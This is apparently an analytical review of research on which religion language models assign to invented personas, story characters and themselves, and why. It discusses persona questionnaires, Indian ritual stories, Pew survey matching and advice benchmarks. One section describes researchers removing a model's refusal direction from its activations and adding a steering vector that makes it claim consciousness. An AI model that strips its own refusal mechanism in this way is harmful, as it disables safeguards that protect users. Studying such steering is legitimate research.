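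This extrapolates the correlation well beyond the range where most people score, so the exact figures are not very trustworthy. The psychoticism scale is also rather unreliable, which lowers any correlation measured with it. But even after a generous correction for that, about a quarter of the llama-3.1-70b personas would be Christian. The model gets the direction of the correlation right but greatly exaggerates its strength, much as gpt-4o-mini did when it made every Millennial unaffiliated.

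Among the 124 students who never went to church, Francis found almost no correlation between psychoticism and either intrinsic or extrinsic religiosity (−0.004 and −0.015). Among those who attended at least monthly, the correlations were small and not significant. Francis concludes that the usual generalisation about psychoticism and religion is misleading unless researchers specify the kind of religiosity and the population. This is not a strong objection to Amidei and colleagues' reading, because a one-word entry on a form mostly separates believers from non-believers, and the correlation appeared in the full sample, which included both.

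A bigger problem is that little of the research covers atheism. Most of the studies Francis reviews measured churchgoing or attitudes to Christianity, so they can't explain why one Llama model chose mostly "atheist" and the other mostly "agnostic". In a community survey, *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, non-believers scored higher than believers on two psychopathic traits, but the difference was at most small. Psychopathy also differs from psychoticism, although the two overlap.

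It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned the research finding or a stereotype, because a model that had picked up the godless rebel from novels and films would shift in the same direction. Amidei and colleagues suspect a stereotype in another of their results. With psychoticism at its maximum, the share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 30% to 94% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% in claude-3.5-sonnet, and they know of no research that links the two. The religious shift is less troubling because the correlation there is real, but that doesn't justify turning a weak tendency into a rule. Someone who used llama-3.1-70b's personas in place of survey respondents would find no Christians among the rule-breakers.

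### What the comparison leaves out

The simulated students in the base condition are an unusual group. One of the questionnaire's scales measures how favourably people present themselves, for example by denying that they have ever cheated at a game or taken even a pin that belonged to someone else. The simulated students average 5.89 out of 6 on this scale, while real students score near the middle. They also score half as high as real students on psychoticism and are much less outgoing.

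The 61% Christian share in llama-3.1-70b may not be a default, since the model may have made personas Christian because of their honest and obedient answers. If it would make only 30% of personas Christian without a questionnaire, about half of the fall to zero would come from removing signs of obedience and the rest from adding signs of rebellion. The odds ratio of 206 is good evidence that the answers change the persona's religion, but it compares rule-breakers with unusually well-behaved people, so it doesn't measure the change from a prompt with no questionnaire answers.

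The researchers also generated 826 random questionnaires as a control, drawing each answer separately so that every question kept roughly the same share of "yes" answers. The averages stayed about the same, but the answers no longer formed coherent personalities. The researchers used this set to check whether the personas' answers were consistent, but neither the main tables nor the appendix reports religion figures for it. Those figures would show whether coherent personalities matter. They wouldn't reveal the default either, because the random answers still describe equally well-behaved people on average. To find the default, the researchers would need to run the same form with no questionnaire.

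The models are also fairly old. The newest is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer ones may behave differently, but not necessarily better. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, invent 10,000 personas each. They measured how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity predicted others such as occupation and social class, though religion wasn't among the traits. Newer models weren't consistently less biased, and some biases that had faded in one generation returned in a later one.

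A final difficulty is that the form, like Wang and colleagues' prompt, requires an entry for religion. *Who Should Be Generated?* tested six newer models with two kinds of prompt, one that required a character's religion and one that didn't mention it. The researchers never pool the two sets of results, because asking for demographic details can change the character. They could score religion for all six models only when the prompt required it, probably because many characters otherwise had no stated religion. All seven of the personas that Amidei and colleagues print in full are agnostic, but only one of the biographies mentions it. For the other six, the word appears only on the form, and the model might not have given them a religious position if the form hadn't required one.

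## Stories about births, weddings and funerals in India

Most of the profiles and personas above were Christian or had no religion, but in stories set in India, the default can be Hinduism. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in four Indian states. The prompts named the ritual and the state but no religion.

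Half of the prompts also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste, the hereditary social group they belong to. The researchers coded religion only in stories from the other half, so the results on religion come from 3,600 stories, 100 for each combination of state, ritual and wording.

The plain prompt asked for a 500-word story, each time in a fresh conversation. The other two prompts listed the stories the model had already written and asked for either "another story" or "a different story". If a default is weak, a light request for variety should be enough to shift it.

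The researchers then coded each story by the religious signs in it. They coded a story as Hindu if it named a Hindu ritual, god or text, or included something like prasad, the food that worshippers receive after temple prayers. They coded it as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque or an Islamic ritual. They used "Other" for Christianity, Sikhism, Buddhism, Jainism and tribal religions.

### How far the requests for variety moved the default

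The table gives the percentage of stories that were Hindu.

| State (Hindu share in the census) | Ritual | "A story" | "Another story" | "A different story" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan (88%) | Birth | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| | Death | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| | Wedding | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Odisha (94%) | Birth | 100 | 79 | 85 |
| | Death | 83 | 46 | 3 |
| | Wedding | 97 | 90 | 94 |
| Tamil Nadu (87%) | Birth | 100 | 99 | 100 |
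| | Death | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| | Wedding | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uttar Pradesh (80%) | Birth | 98 | 95 | 100 |
| | Death | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| | Wedding | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hindus are a large majority in all four states, but their share of the model's stories is well above their share in the census. If the 1,200 stories from the plain prompt had matched the census, about 108 would have been Muslim. The published percentages add up to about two Muslim stories. Asking for "another story" raised the number to about 20, while asking for "a different story" produced only one. Uttar Pradesh is 19% Muslim, compared with 14.2% for India as a whole according to *FairI Tales* (2025), a fairness test for Indian contexts. Yet every "different" story for Uttar Pradesh with a clear religion was Hindu.

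Requests for variety lower the mean Hindu share across the four states, but this average is misleading because almost all of the change comes from Odisha. The mean falls from 98% with the plain prompt to 91% with "another" and 89% with "a different", which is close to the census average of 87%. In the other three states, the mean for the same prompts is 99.6%, 97.8% and 98.8%, against a census average of 85%.

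In Odisha, the stories moved from Hinduism to "Other" and never to Islam. Many of them describe a "tribal ritual" without naming a tribe. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because 22% of Odisha's people belong to tribes, far more than in Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh. The model also invented more ritual names for Odisha than for any other state (96 stories, compared with 26 for Uttar Pradesh), so some of this variety doesn't reflect real rituals.

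The comparison with the census is also unreliable for Odisha. If 94% of the state is Hindu and 22% is tribal, at least 16% must be both. So a story that the researchers coded as "Other" because of a tribal ritual could be about someone the census counts as Hindu. Seth and colleagues write that the plain prompt significantly overrepresents Hindus in every state and for every ritual, but their chart shows 83% for deaths in Odisha, below the census figure of 94%.

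The stories written when the prompt asked for variety are also not independent. Each prompt contained the earlier stories, so a set of 100 seems to be one long chain. If an early story about a death in Odisha is tribal, later ones may copy it, so a handful of stories could have caused the jump to 97% "Other". Copying could also keep the stories from other states Hindu, since a model that has just read 50 Hindu stories may take "another story" to mean another of the same kind. Running ten chains of ten stories instead would show how much the results depend on how a chain starts.

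Caste sometimes changed more readily than religion. The "General" castes are those outside the groups that qualify for affirmative action. In birth stories from Rajasthan, their share fell from 70% with the plain prompt to 16% with "another" and 27%, which matches their share of the population, with "a different". In Uttar Pradesh, where they make up 20% of the population, their share fell only from 76% to 73% with "another" and 65% with "a different". These results don't establish that religion is the firmer default, because the prompts for caste mention caste, which gives the model a hint about what to vary, while the prompts for religion never mention religion.

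Seth and colleagues considered asking for a story "with another religion as the backdrop", but rejected this because the model would simply follow the instruction, which would reveal little about its default. Verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, is stronger than asking for "a different story" but still doesn't name religion. The prompt asks for several answers at once, each with its probability, and the researcher then draws from that list. If GPT-4 Turbo offered a Muslim wedding in Uttar Pradesh as one of five options, with a probability of 15%, the default would just be the answer it gives first. If all five weddings were Hindu, the default would be much firmer.

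### How 60/40 in the text could become 95/5 in the stories

Seth and colleagues conjecture that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency that turns even a slight advantage for a dominant group in the training text into near-total dominance in the output. They point out that Wikipedia and other common training sources contain a lot of text about Indian Muslims, so missing data is an unlikely explanation.

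Suppose that 60% of the relevant stories in the training text are Hindu and 40% are Muslim. A model that reproduced these proportions would write 60 Hindu stories out of 100, and one that always chose the likelier religion would write 100. A simple way to describe the cases in between is to raise both shares to a power k and rescale them:

Hindu share of output = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ)

With k = 1 the share stays at 60%. With k = 3 it is 77%, and with k = 7.3 it is 95%, because odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5 to the power of 7.3, or about 19 to 1. If the training text resembled the census, the actual results would require less amplification. For Uttar Pradesh, a k of about 3.5 would turn the 80/19 split between Hindus and Muslims into the ratio in the plain-prompt stories, although that estimate is based on only two Muslim stories.

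Seth and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's tendency to favour statistically likely output. But they ran GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it picks the next one, and at 1 it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. So picking words can't have amplified the effect, and the probabilities must already have been lopsided.

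Post-training is a plausible cause. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), human raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training a model on those preferences rewards typical answers for being typical. This has much the same effect as raising k, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews research that traces the loss of variety to post-training. In one of the studies it covers, training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, repeated answers all had the same meaning. But factual questions often have only one right answer, so this is weaker evidence about stories.

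There is also evidence that models don't always favor the likeliest outcome. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. In Seth and colleagues' wedding stories, only 2% to 14% of real marriages in the four states cross the broad caste categories, yet GPT-4 Turbo wrote about such marriages more often than that in every state. If it always favored the likeliest outcome, it would have written about almost none. Perhaps writers find these marriages more interesting than ordinary ones, which would make them more common in text than in life.

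The same distinction could explain the Hindu default without any amplification. What matters is how often text about "a birth ritual from the state of Uttar Pradesh" is about Muslims, not how much text about Indian Muslims exists. A writer describing a Muslim ceremony may well call it Muslim and not mention the state. If 98% of the text that fits the prompt is Hindu, the model is copying its data faithfully. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise separates bias in the data from mode collapse, its term for a model concentrating too heavily on the most common patterns in that data.

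To confirm the conjecture, researchers would need to know what the model was trained on. They could take an open model with public training data, count how often each religion appears in passages that match the prompt, and compare the counts with those from the model's stories. Such tracing is feasible, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That case also suggests that a default could come from post-training, where a few thousand examples might influence the model more than whatever is most common in the much larger body of earlier training text.

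Running the same prompts on the base model and its post-trained version would show at which stage the split widens. The most direct test would be to train copies of a small model on stories with different mixes of two religions. If a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, raising one religion from 45% to 55% of the text should raise its share of the output by about ten points. With k = 7.3, its share would jump from 19% to 81%. A jump that large, with the more common religion in the output changing near an even mix, would be strong evidence for winner-take-all.

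### Where a secular default could hide

Seth and colleagues chose births, weddings and deaths because these rituals are closely tied to religion and caste in India. That choice makes religion easy to observe, but it also nearly rules out a secular answer. A model that leaves religion out of most stories about Indian life would still mention it in a story about a death ritual.

Any secular stories the model wrote would mostly be missing from the results. The researchers labelled about 8% of stories "uncertain" because their content was conflicting or didn't clearly indicate a religion, and generally excluded them. The label also covers plainly religious stories that don't clearly belong to one religion. In one example, a family in Uttar Pradesh celebrates the birth of a son with a "Saathiya ceremony", prays and invokes "the Gods". The parents are called Mohan and Malti, common Hindu names,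 but the coding relied on things such as rituals, deities and places of worship.

The exclusions can't overturn the main finding, because Hindu stories would still dominate if every uncertain story were secular. But they make it impossible to say how often the model left religion out. A breakdown of the exclusions by state and ritual would help, since 8% overall could mean almost none in one set of stories and a large share in another. The Rajasthan figures for "different" wedding stories add up to only 93%, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining 7%.

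Writing in English may also increase the number of uncertain stories. In Bangla, Hindus and Muslims use different words for some relatives, so a story can reveal a family's religion just by mentioning an uncle. However, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) found in *BanglaSocialBench* that 12 models answering in Bangla sometimes mixed up the two sets of terms.

A better test for a secular default would use events that don't require religion, such as a train journey or a first day at work, in the same four states. It would count "no religion mentioned" as a separate result and keep those stories in the total. It should also include a prompt that doesn't name a state or country, because without one it is unclear how much of the Hindu default comes from the setting and how much from the word "ritual".

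### Other countries and prompt languages

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used everyday events of this kind in *StereoTales*, the full study behind Giskard's test of 23 models. Their 36 scenarios include going to a job interview. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character and left the model to fill in the rest. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages.

The language of the prompt strongly affected where characters came from. Among characters with a known origin, 83.6% were South Asian when the prompt was in Hindi, and 47.5% were Middle Eastern when it was in Arabic. With Portuguese prompts, 79.5% were Latin American and only 2.7% were European. With English prompts, 37.4% were Latin American and 33.3% were North American. The default therefore tends to follow the region that a model associates with a language, though not always the largest group in that region.

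One might expect religion to follow the same pattern, with Hindu characters in Hindi stories and Muslim characters in Arabic ones. Le Jeune and colleagues made a similar assumption for a later analysis, assigning each language a religion that its speakers would take for granted: Hinduism for Hindi, Islam for Arabic, atheism or agnosticism for Chinese, and Christianity for the other seven. These are the researchers' judgements about the speakers, not counts of the characters' religions. Their public dataset records each protagonist's religion, with "unknown" as an option, so anyone could check whether the characters' religions match these assignments. The count would have to leave out prompts that fixed the character's religion or origin.

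The same study also tested general instructions, and the results resemble those from India. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" did not measurably change the number of associations between traits. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced that number from 393 to 327.

Changing the prompt's language doesn't always change which religion a model favours. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Demidova and colleagues in which models simulated debates between followers of different religions. The Christian side won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in English, Russian or Arabic. This result is a reason to measure the default in each language instead of inferring it from the speakers' majority religion, although winning a debate is different from being the religion a model gives a character when the prompt doesn't specify one.

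## Survey questions about belief, and where a secular default may come from

The models in the last three sections gave religions to people they had invented. Researchers can also ask a model survey questions directly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine models, now mainly of historical interest, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns to family life. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Twelve of these groups are defined by religion, including atheists, agnostics and "nothing in particular".

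The models didn't write out their answers. Instead, the researchers read off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter and scaled these to add up to 1. This produces a spread of opinion for the model, which they could compare with the spread in a group. For a question with N options in order, the match is

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The researchers averaged the match over all the questions.

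| Model | Protestants | Agnostics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs, base) | 0.811 | 0.782 | −0.029 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) | 0.797 | 0.781 | −0.016 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.787 | 0.767 | −0.020 |
| text-davinci-001 (post-trained) | 0.712 | 0.714 | +0.002 |
| text-davinci-002 (post-trained) | 0.755 | 0.770 | +0.015 |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 0.694 | 0.716 | +0.022 |

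The base model davinci matched Protestants better than agnostics, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 matched agnostics better. But text-davinci-003 matched both groups worse than davinci did, because it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while the members of any real group disagree with each other. Its match with Protestants fell further than its match with agnostics. AI21's post-training narrowed the gap between the two groups without reversing it. The OpenAI comparison also mixes the effect of post-training with a change of base model, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 come from code-davinci-002, not davinci.

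These differences are small. On a question with four options, a difference of 0.022 is about one-fifteenth of a step along the scale.

These results also reveal little about religious belief. Only about a dozen of the questions are about religion, and a person can share most of an agnostic's opinions on guns and privacy while going to church every week. American agnostics tend to be liberal and well educated, and text-davinci-003 had larger gaps by both politics and education. It scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for the very conservative, and 0.716 for people with postgraduate degrees and 0.684 for those who didn't finish high school. If the model had become more secular, it should have moved towards all the unaffiliated, but it matched the "nothing in particular" group (0.699) slightly worse than Catholics (0.701). On questions about religion, it came closest to conservatives.

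### A model's own answer and its guess about a person

A model that answers a question about belief may be answering for itself or guessing what some person would say. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested both with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models rated their confidence in religious beliefs, such as that God answers prayer, and in scientific ones, from 1 ("not so confident") to 7 ("completely confident"). In one version the model answered as itself, and in the other the prompt described a real participant in an earlier study, including their age, education and religious affiliation, and told the model to answer as that person.

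| Who answers | Religious beliefs | Scientific beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The human participants | 5.39 | 5.93 |
| Models answering as those participants | 5.08 to 5.49 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Models answering as themselves | 2.10 to 3.38 | 5.48 to 6.07 |

The models' own answers differ from their guesses at participants' answers by two or three points on religion and hardly at all on science. Part of the gap comes from the wording. When a model played a participant, the prompt introduced the statement as "a religious or spiritual belief that you hold", which was true of the participant, but when the model answered as itself, the prompt presented the statement only as a claim to consider.

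A low rating on this scale doesn't amount to disbelief either, because someone who thinks the matter unknowable could honestly choose "not so confident". At the end of a prompt about a fictional village, Guan also asked the models how likely six religious claims were to be true, from 0 ("certainly false") to 100 ("certainly true"). The averages ranged from 27 to 45, which is closer to an agnostic's answer than to an atheist's. For scientific claims, they ranged from 77 to 89.

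The models predicted the strength of believers' convictions well, but were worse at predicting their reactions. When a trusted expert called the workings of a religious belief "a mystery", the human participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points. The simulated participants' confidence changed less, by between −0.25 and +0.09 points.

A model's own answer is therefore poor evidence of how it will describe other people. When answering as itself, Llama-3.3-70B gave the religious claims an average of 29, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 33. In the questionnaire study by Amidei and colleagues, an earlier Llama model of the same size mostly invented Christians, and an earlier Claude Sonnet invented agnostics. The versions differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but two models that give religious claims similarly low ratings can apparently have very different defaults for invented people. Asking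 a model "What is your religion?" and asking it for a character's religion measure different things, so a bias study should report the results separately.

### Making a model claim to be conscious

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, altered how a model answers questions about its own mind and then asked it about religion. They used three small post-trained models whose internals are open to researchers: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As a model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected activations from 2,472 examples in which an assistant either affirmed or denied being conscious, averaged each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v. They added a multiple c of it to the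 activations x while the model answered:

x′ = x + c·v

This makes the model say it is conscious. In a separate condition, the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which they had found by comparing 260 harmful instructions with 260 harmless ones.

They then asked each version of the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of these, 42 fall under religion. The scores below run from −1 to +1, where +1 is full belief.

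| Question | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there life after death? | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 |

The question about life after death offers only "yes" and "no", so a score of −0.73 corresponds to a probability of about 13% for "yes". Adding the consciousness direction raised this probability to about 76%, close to the 80% of people who say yes. Across all the religion questions, adding the consciousness direction and removing refusals both brought the models' answers closer to people's, but adding the direction had nearly four times the effect.

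The religion questions include how often the respondent prays, but Kim and colleagues give no separate result for it. It is also an odd question to ask a chatbot. The same list includes whether the respondent had a bar or bat mitzvah and whether they keep a religious object at home. A model has no home, so "no" is the correct answer and is not a sign of irreligion. A model that answered these questions more like a human would be less accurate.

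The unaltered models may not have had a secular default on God. Their score of +0.03 is neutral, and it could come from a preference for the middle options or from an even split between belief and disbelief. In another test, the models reasoned before answering a question about God, and the average rose from 4.58 in the unaltered models to 4.81 without refusals and 5.01 with the consciousness direction. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 6 in some places and 0 to 10 in others. The unaltered models' average leans towards belief on the first scale and slightly towards doubt on the second. Gemma-2-2B's answer was 5.00 in every condition.

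The consciousness direction may also mostly make a model say yes to claims about itself, or to claims in general. Guan built such a direction from the same public set of examples and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It raised the models' ratings of claims that they have feelings, but it raised their ratings of plainly false claims, such as holding a passport, by almost the same amount. In Qwen3.5-9B, the shifts were 3.5 and 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Kim and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, because the largest rise among their 13 supernatural beliefs was for vampires, which went from "probably does not exist" to "probably does exist". Most Americans say they believe in God and an afterlife, so a model that says yes more often will look more like them.

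However, indiscriminate agreement can't explain all the results. The questions about hope and optimism include negative statements, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and answers in that category also moved closer to people's. Separate results for the negatively worded questions would help show how much of the change comes from indiscriminate agreement.

Kim and colleagues suggest that training assistants not to claim consciousness also suppresses spiritual belief, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested for a causal link. Scores from their three models give the idea mixed support, though three models can't establish much either way. Gemma-2-9B rated its own consciousness at 0.00 out of 10, and Llama-3-8B rated its own at 5.34. If denying consciousness reduced belief in God, Gemma-2-9B should score lower on that belief, but it scored 4.55 and Llama-3-8B scored 4.13.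 Belief in ghosts, witches and the like did follow the expected order, with 0.78 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.73 for Llama-3-8B.

### Four possible causes

Researchers and commentators have several explanations for secular defaults, and each predicts something different about where the default should appear.

| Explanation | Base model | Assistant answering for itself | Assistant describing an unspecified person |
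|---|---|---|---|
| Training text seldom states religion | Already secular | Secular | Secular |
| Human raters preferred secular answers | Not secular | Secular | Probably secular |
| Developers trained the assistant to claim no faith | Not secular | Secular | Not secular |
| Caution about a sensitive topic | Not secular | Abstains or stays neutral | Abstains or picks a non-committal label |

Writers seldom mention a religion when they expect readers to assume it, and a model trained on their text may learn to leave religion out too. This would better explain why a model leaves religion out of advice and stories than why it picks "agnostic" on a form, because text that doesn't mention religion doesn't supply that label.

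If the training text were the main cause, base models should already be secular. In the 2023 study, all four base models matched the opinions of Protestants and Catholics better than those of agnostics and atheists. This counts against the text explanation, although people with no particular religion scored about as high as the Christians. The scores cover opinions in general, so they are only indirect evidence. A stronger objection is that the Llama and Claude personas have opposite defaults, even though the developers of both models presumably used much of the same web text.

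Differences in training text could still matter. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* identifies xAI's grok-4.20 as an outlier that mentions religion more than most models, and notes that Grok has learned from posts on X, where people often argue about religion. It also notes that Grok may simply be less cautious than other models.

**Rater preferences.** To reward the answers that raters prefer, developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict those preferences and scores the assistant's answers. If the raters are mostly young, educated and secular, the assistant could pick up their preferences. Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, many of whom were young and had college degrees. But they caution that OpenAI hasn't published who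 rated answers for its commercial models.

Later evidence mostly counts against this explanation. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven public reward models to score answers to 493 of the same Pew questions. The models' scores agreed best with the views of people from the American South who had little formal education, nearly the opposite of secular graduates. The base model davinci also best matched Southerners among regions and people without a high school diploma among education levels, so reward models may keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from. Commercial reward models could differ from these public ones.

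The timing doesn't fit well either. Developers usually train a model on example conversations before they train it on preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages and found that the examples largely set the models' stances. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by only one point and support for immigration by 15. Standard preference training then changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

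Bhatia and colleagues report these results for immigration, abortion and climate change, but not for religion. The OpenAI models do fit the same pattern, though. text-davinci-002 was trained on human-written examples and already leaned towards agnostics by 0.015, which is most of the 0.022 lean in text-davinci-003. The WildChat result also suggests how a default could pass between models, since a model trained on GPT-3.5's conversations might well make personas agnostic too.

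Developers may train an assistant to describe itself as a program without beliefs or experiences. "I have no religion" would then be part of the role, much like having no home town. Guan's results support this, because the same models went from doubt to belief when prompted to play a religious person. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B tended towards a mystical role when researchers altered its activations to push it away from the assistant role. When told to act as a researcher, the altered model called itself "a weaver of threads, a seeker of truth". This suggests that the sober tone belongs to the assistant role, although mystical language isn't the same as religious belief.

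This explanation is much less convincing for invented people. The assistant's own lack of religion doesn't explain why an accountant in Minneapolis would be agnostic, so either the assistant's answers about itself influence claude-3.5-sonnet's personas or the personas have a different cause. GPT-4o also doesn't always answer as a program. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was asked World Values Survey questions about what is important in its life, it rated family, friends and work as very important and religion as not very important. If it had only been reporting that it is software, it would have rated family low as well.

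A secular default may come from caution. GPT-4o's only lower rating in that list was for politics, which it called not important at all. People often avoid discussing politics and religion, and an assistant that has learned to stay out of arguments might play both down. Caution would also explain why a model enters the non-committal "agnostic" when a form requires a character's religion. It also fits the finding that removing the refusal direction made the models more willing to affirm God and an afterlife, even though the researchers derived that direction almost entirely from requests for help with malicious acts.

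Some of the apparent disbelief in life after death may come from how the question was set up. According to the prompt, the models could decline by selecting the neutral option, but the only options were "yes" and "no". A cautious model might answer "no" as the closest option to declining. Researchers could check this by also asking whether death is the end of a person's existence. A cautious model would tend to answer "no" again, whereas one inclined to reject an afterlife would answer "yes".

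Models often take positions, although simple caution also predicts that they would avoid doing so. The text-davinci-003 model put only about 2% of its probability on refusing to answer the Pew questions, far less than the base models did. Guan observes that the low ratings for religious beliefs rule out a general reluctance to doubt religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), models also responded differently to a proposed conversion and to its reverse, though differences between the religions might justify some of that. Avoidance isn't fixed, because *FaithfulBench* (2026) found that advice fits a user's tradition better once the user has disclosed it.

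On this evidence, the assistant role is the best explanation for a model's own answers, and caution is the most plausible one for agnostic characters. Neither rules out the other explanations. Example conversations could teach a model a mild preference for non-committal answers. The tendency to amplify the most likely answer, discussed with the Indian stories, could then make such answers almost universal.

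Guan writes that separating the effects of training text from those of post-training will require comparing base and post-trained versions of the same open models. For religion, the most useful comparison would include a version trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences, and researchers would ask every version for both its own religion and that of an unspecified person. If "agnostic" became the usual answer for unspecified people at that intermediate stage, researchers could search the example conversations for its source.

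## Advice on everyday ethics and on changing religion

People who ask a chatbot about a failing marriage or the death of a parent often don't state their religion, so the model has to advise them without knowing it. Two studies from May 2026 test how models handle religion when they give advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* counts how often models mention religion when a user asks an everyday ethical question, and *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* examines how they respond to a user who is thinking of changing religion. Of the 20 models in the conversion study, 18 also answered the everyday questions, which makes it possible to check whether models that leave religion out also favor having no religion.

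Both studies come from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a partnership of four religiously affiliated American universities. According to Deseret News (2026), these are Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

### 150 questions that don't mention religion

The consortium's AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark contains 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity or whether friends may lie to each other. The researchers asked 27 models each question once, without the background instructions that developers usually add. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored every model's answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious). The researchers then counted an answer as 1 if it referred to any religious idea, practice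 or leader, and as 0 if it didn't.

The average was 0.084, so about 340 of the 4,050 answers mentioned religion. *AIs don't like religion* (Vigliarolo, 2026), an article in The Register, reports that only 2% of answers contained a "meaningful" reference. If that figure covers the same answers, about three in four mentions were passing ones. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion most often, but still in less than 30% of its answers. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) says that nearly all models failed to provide any religious content. That is an exaggeration, since most models mentioned religion in roughly one answer in ten.

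The judge seems to have scored a little more strictly than its rules required. When a user regretted a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, a counsellor, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. The judge gave this answer a 0, although under the rules a passing mention in a list of options earns a 1. The paper also counts meditation as a religious practice, but the judge's instructions don't list it. Even if the judge missed as many mentions as it caught, the rate would only rise to about 17%.

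How the researchers chose the questions matters more. They started with 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions, and a Qwen model cut these to roughly 4,500, keeping only those that didn't use religious language but for which religion would very likely be part of a strong answer. GPT-5 applied a similar filter, which left about 1,100, and the researchers picked 205 of those by hand. They added 138 questions from faith communities and consortium members, then kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what the models did.

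This last step guarantees a large gap. The choice makes sense for a benchmark, because developers learn little from questions that models already answer as people expect. But it also means that 0.084 isn't the rate at which models mention religion when they give advice in general. Estimating that rate would take a random sample of the personal questions people ask.

The filtering also shows that models can identify questions where religion is relevant. Qwen and GPT-5 both picked out questions they classified as needing a religious perspective, but GPT-5 was then one of the 27 models that rarely gave one. GPT-5 had instructions to look for such questions, so this doesn't show that it would identify them unprompted, but an inability to recognize them is unlikely to explain why it left religion out.

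The mismatch was more common in questions from ordinary users than in contributed ones, which suggests that religious universities did not build the result into their questions. Of the 205 WildChat questions, 109 (53%) entered the final benchmark, compared with 41 of the 138 contributed questions (30%). Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the benchmark's 150 questions, and the idea for the project came from the Latter-day Saint church, according to the religion and science site Sinai and Synapses. But the consortium's outlook probably had less effect on the questions than on its decision to treat silence about religion as a fault.

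### What people expected

The researchers surveyed 1,125 US adults to find out when people expect an answer to mention religion. They asked each person to imagine each of ten questions coming up "between two ordinary people" and to rate whether they would expect the answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") through 3 ("maybe") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Most questions received 32 or 33 ratings.

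*Omissive Bias* shows its results by topic only in charts. The Axios article *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the figures for three topics, and Deseret News gives the figures for existential questions.

| Topic | People expecting religion | Model answers mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
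| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

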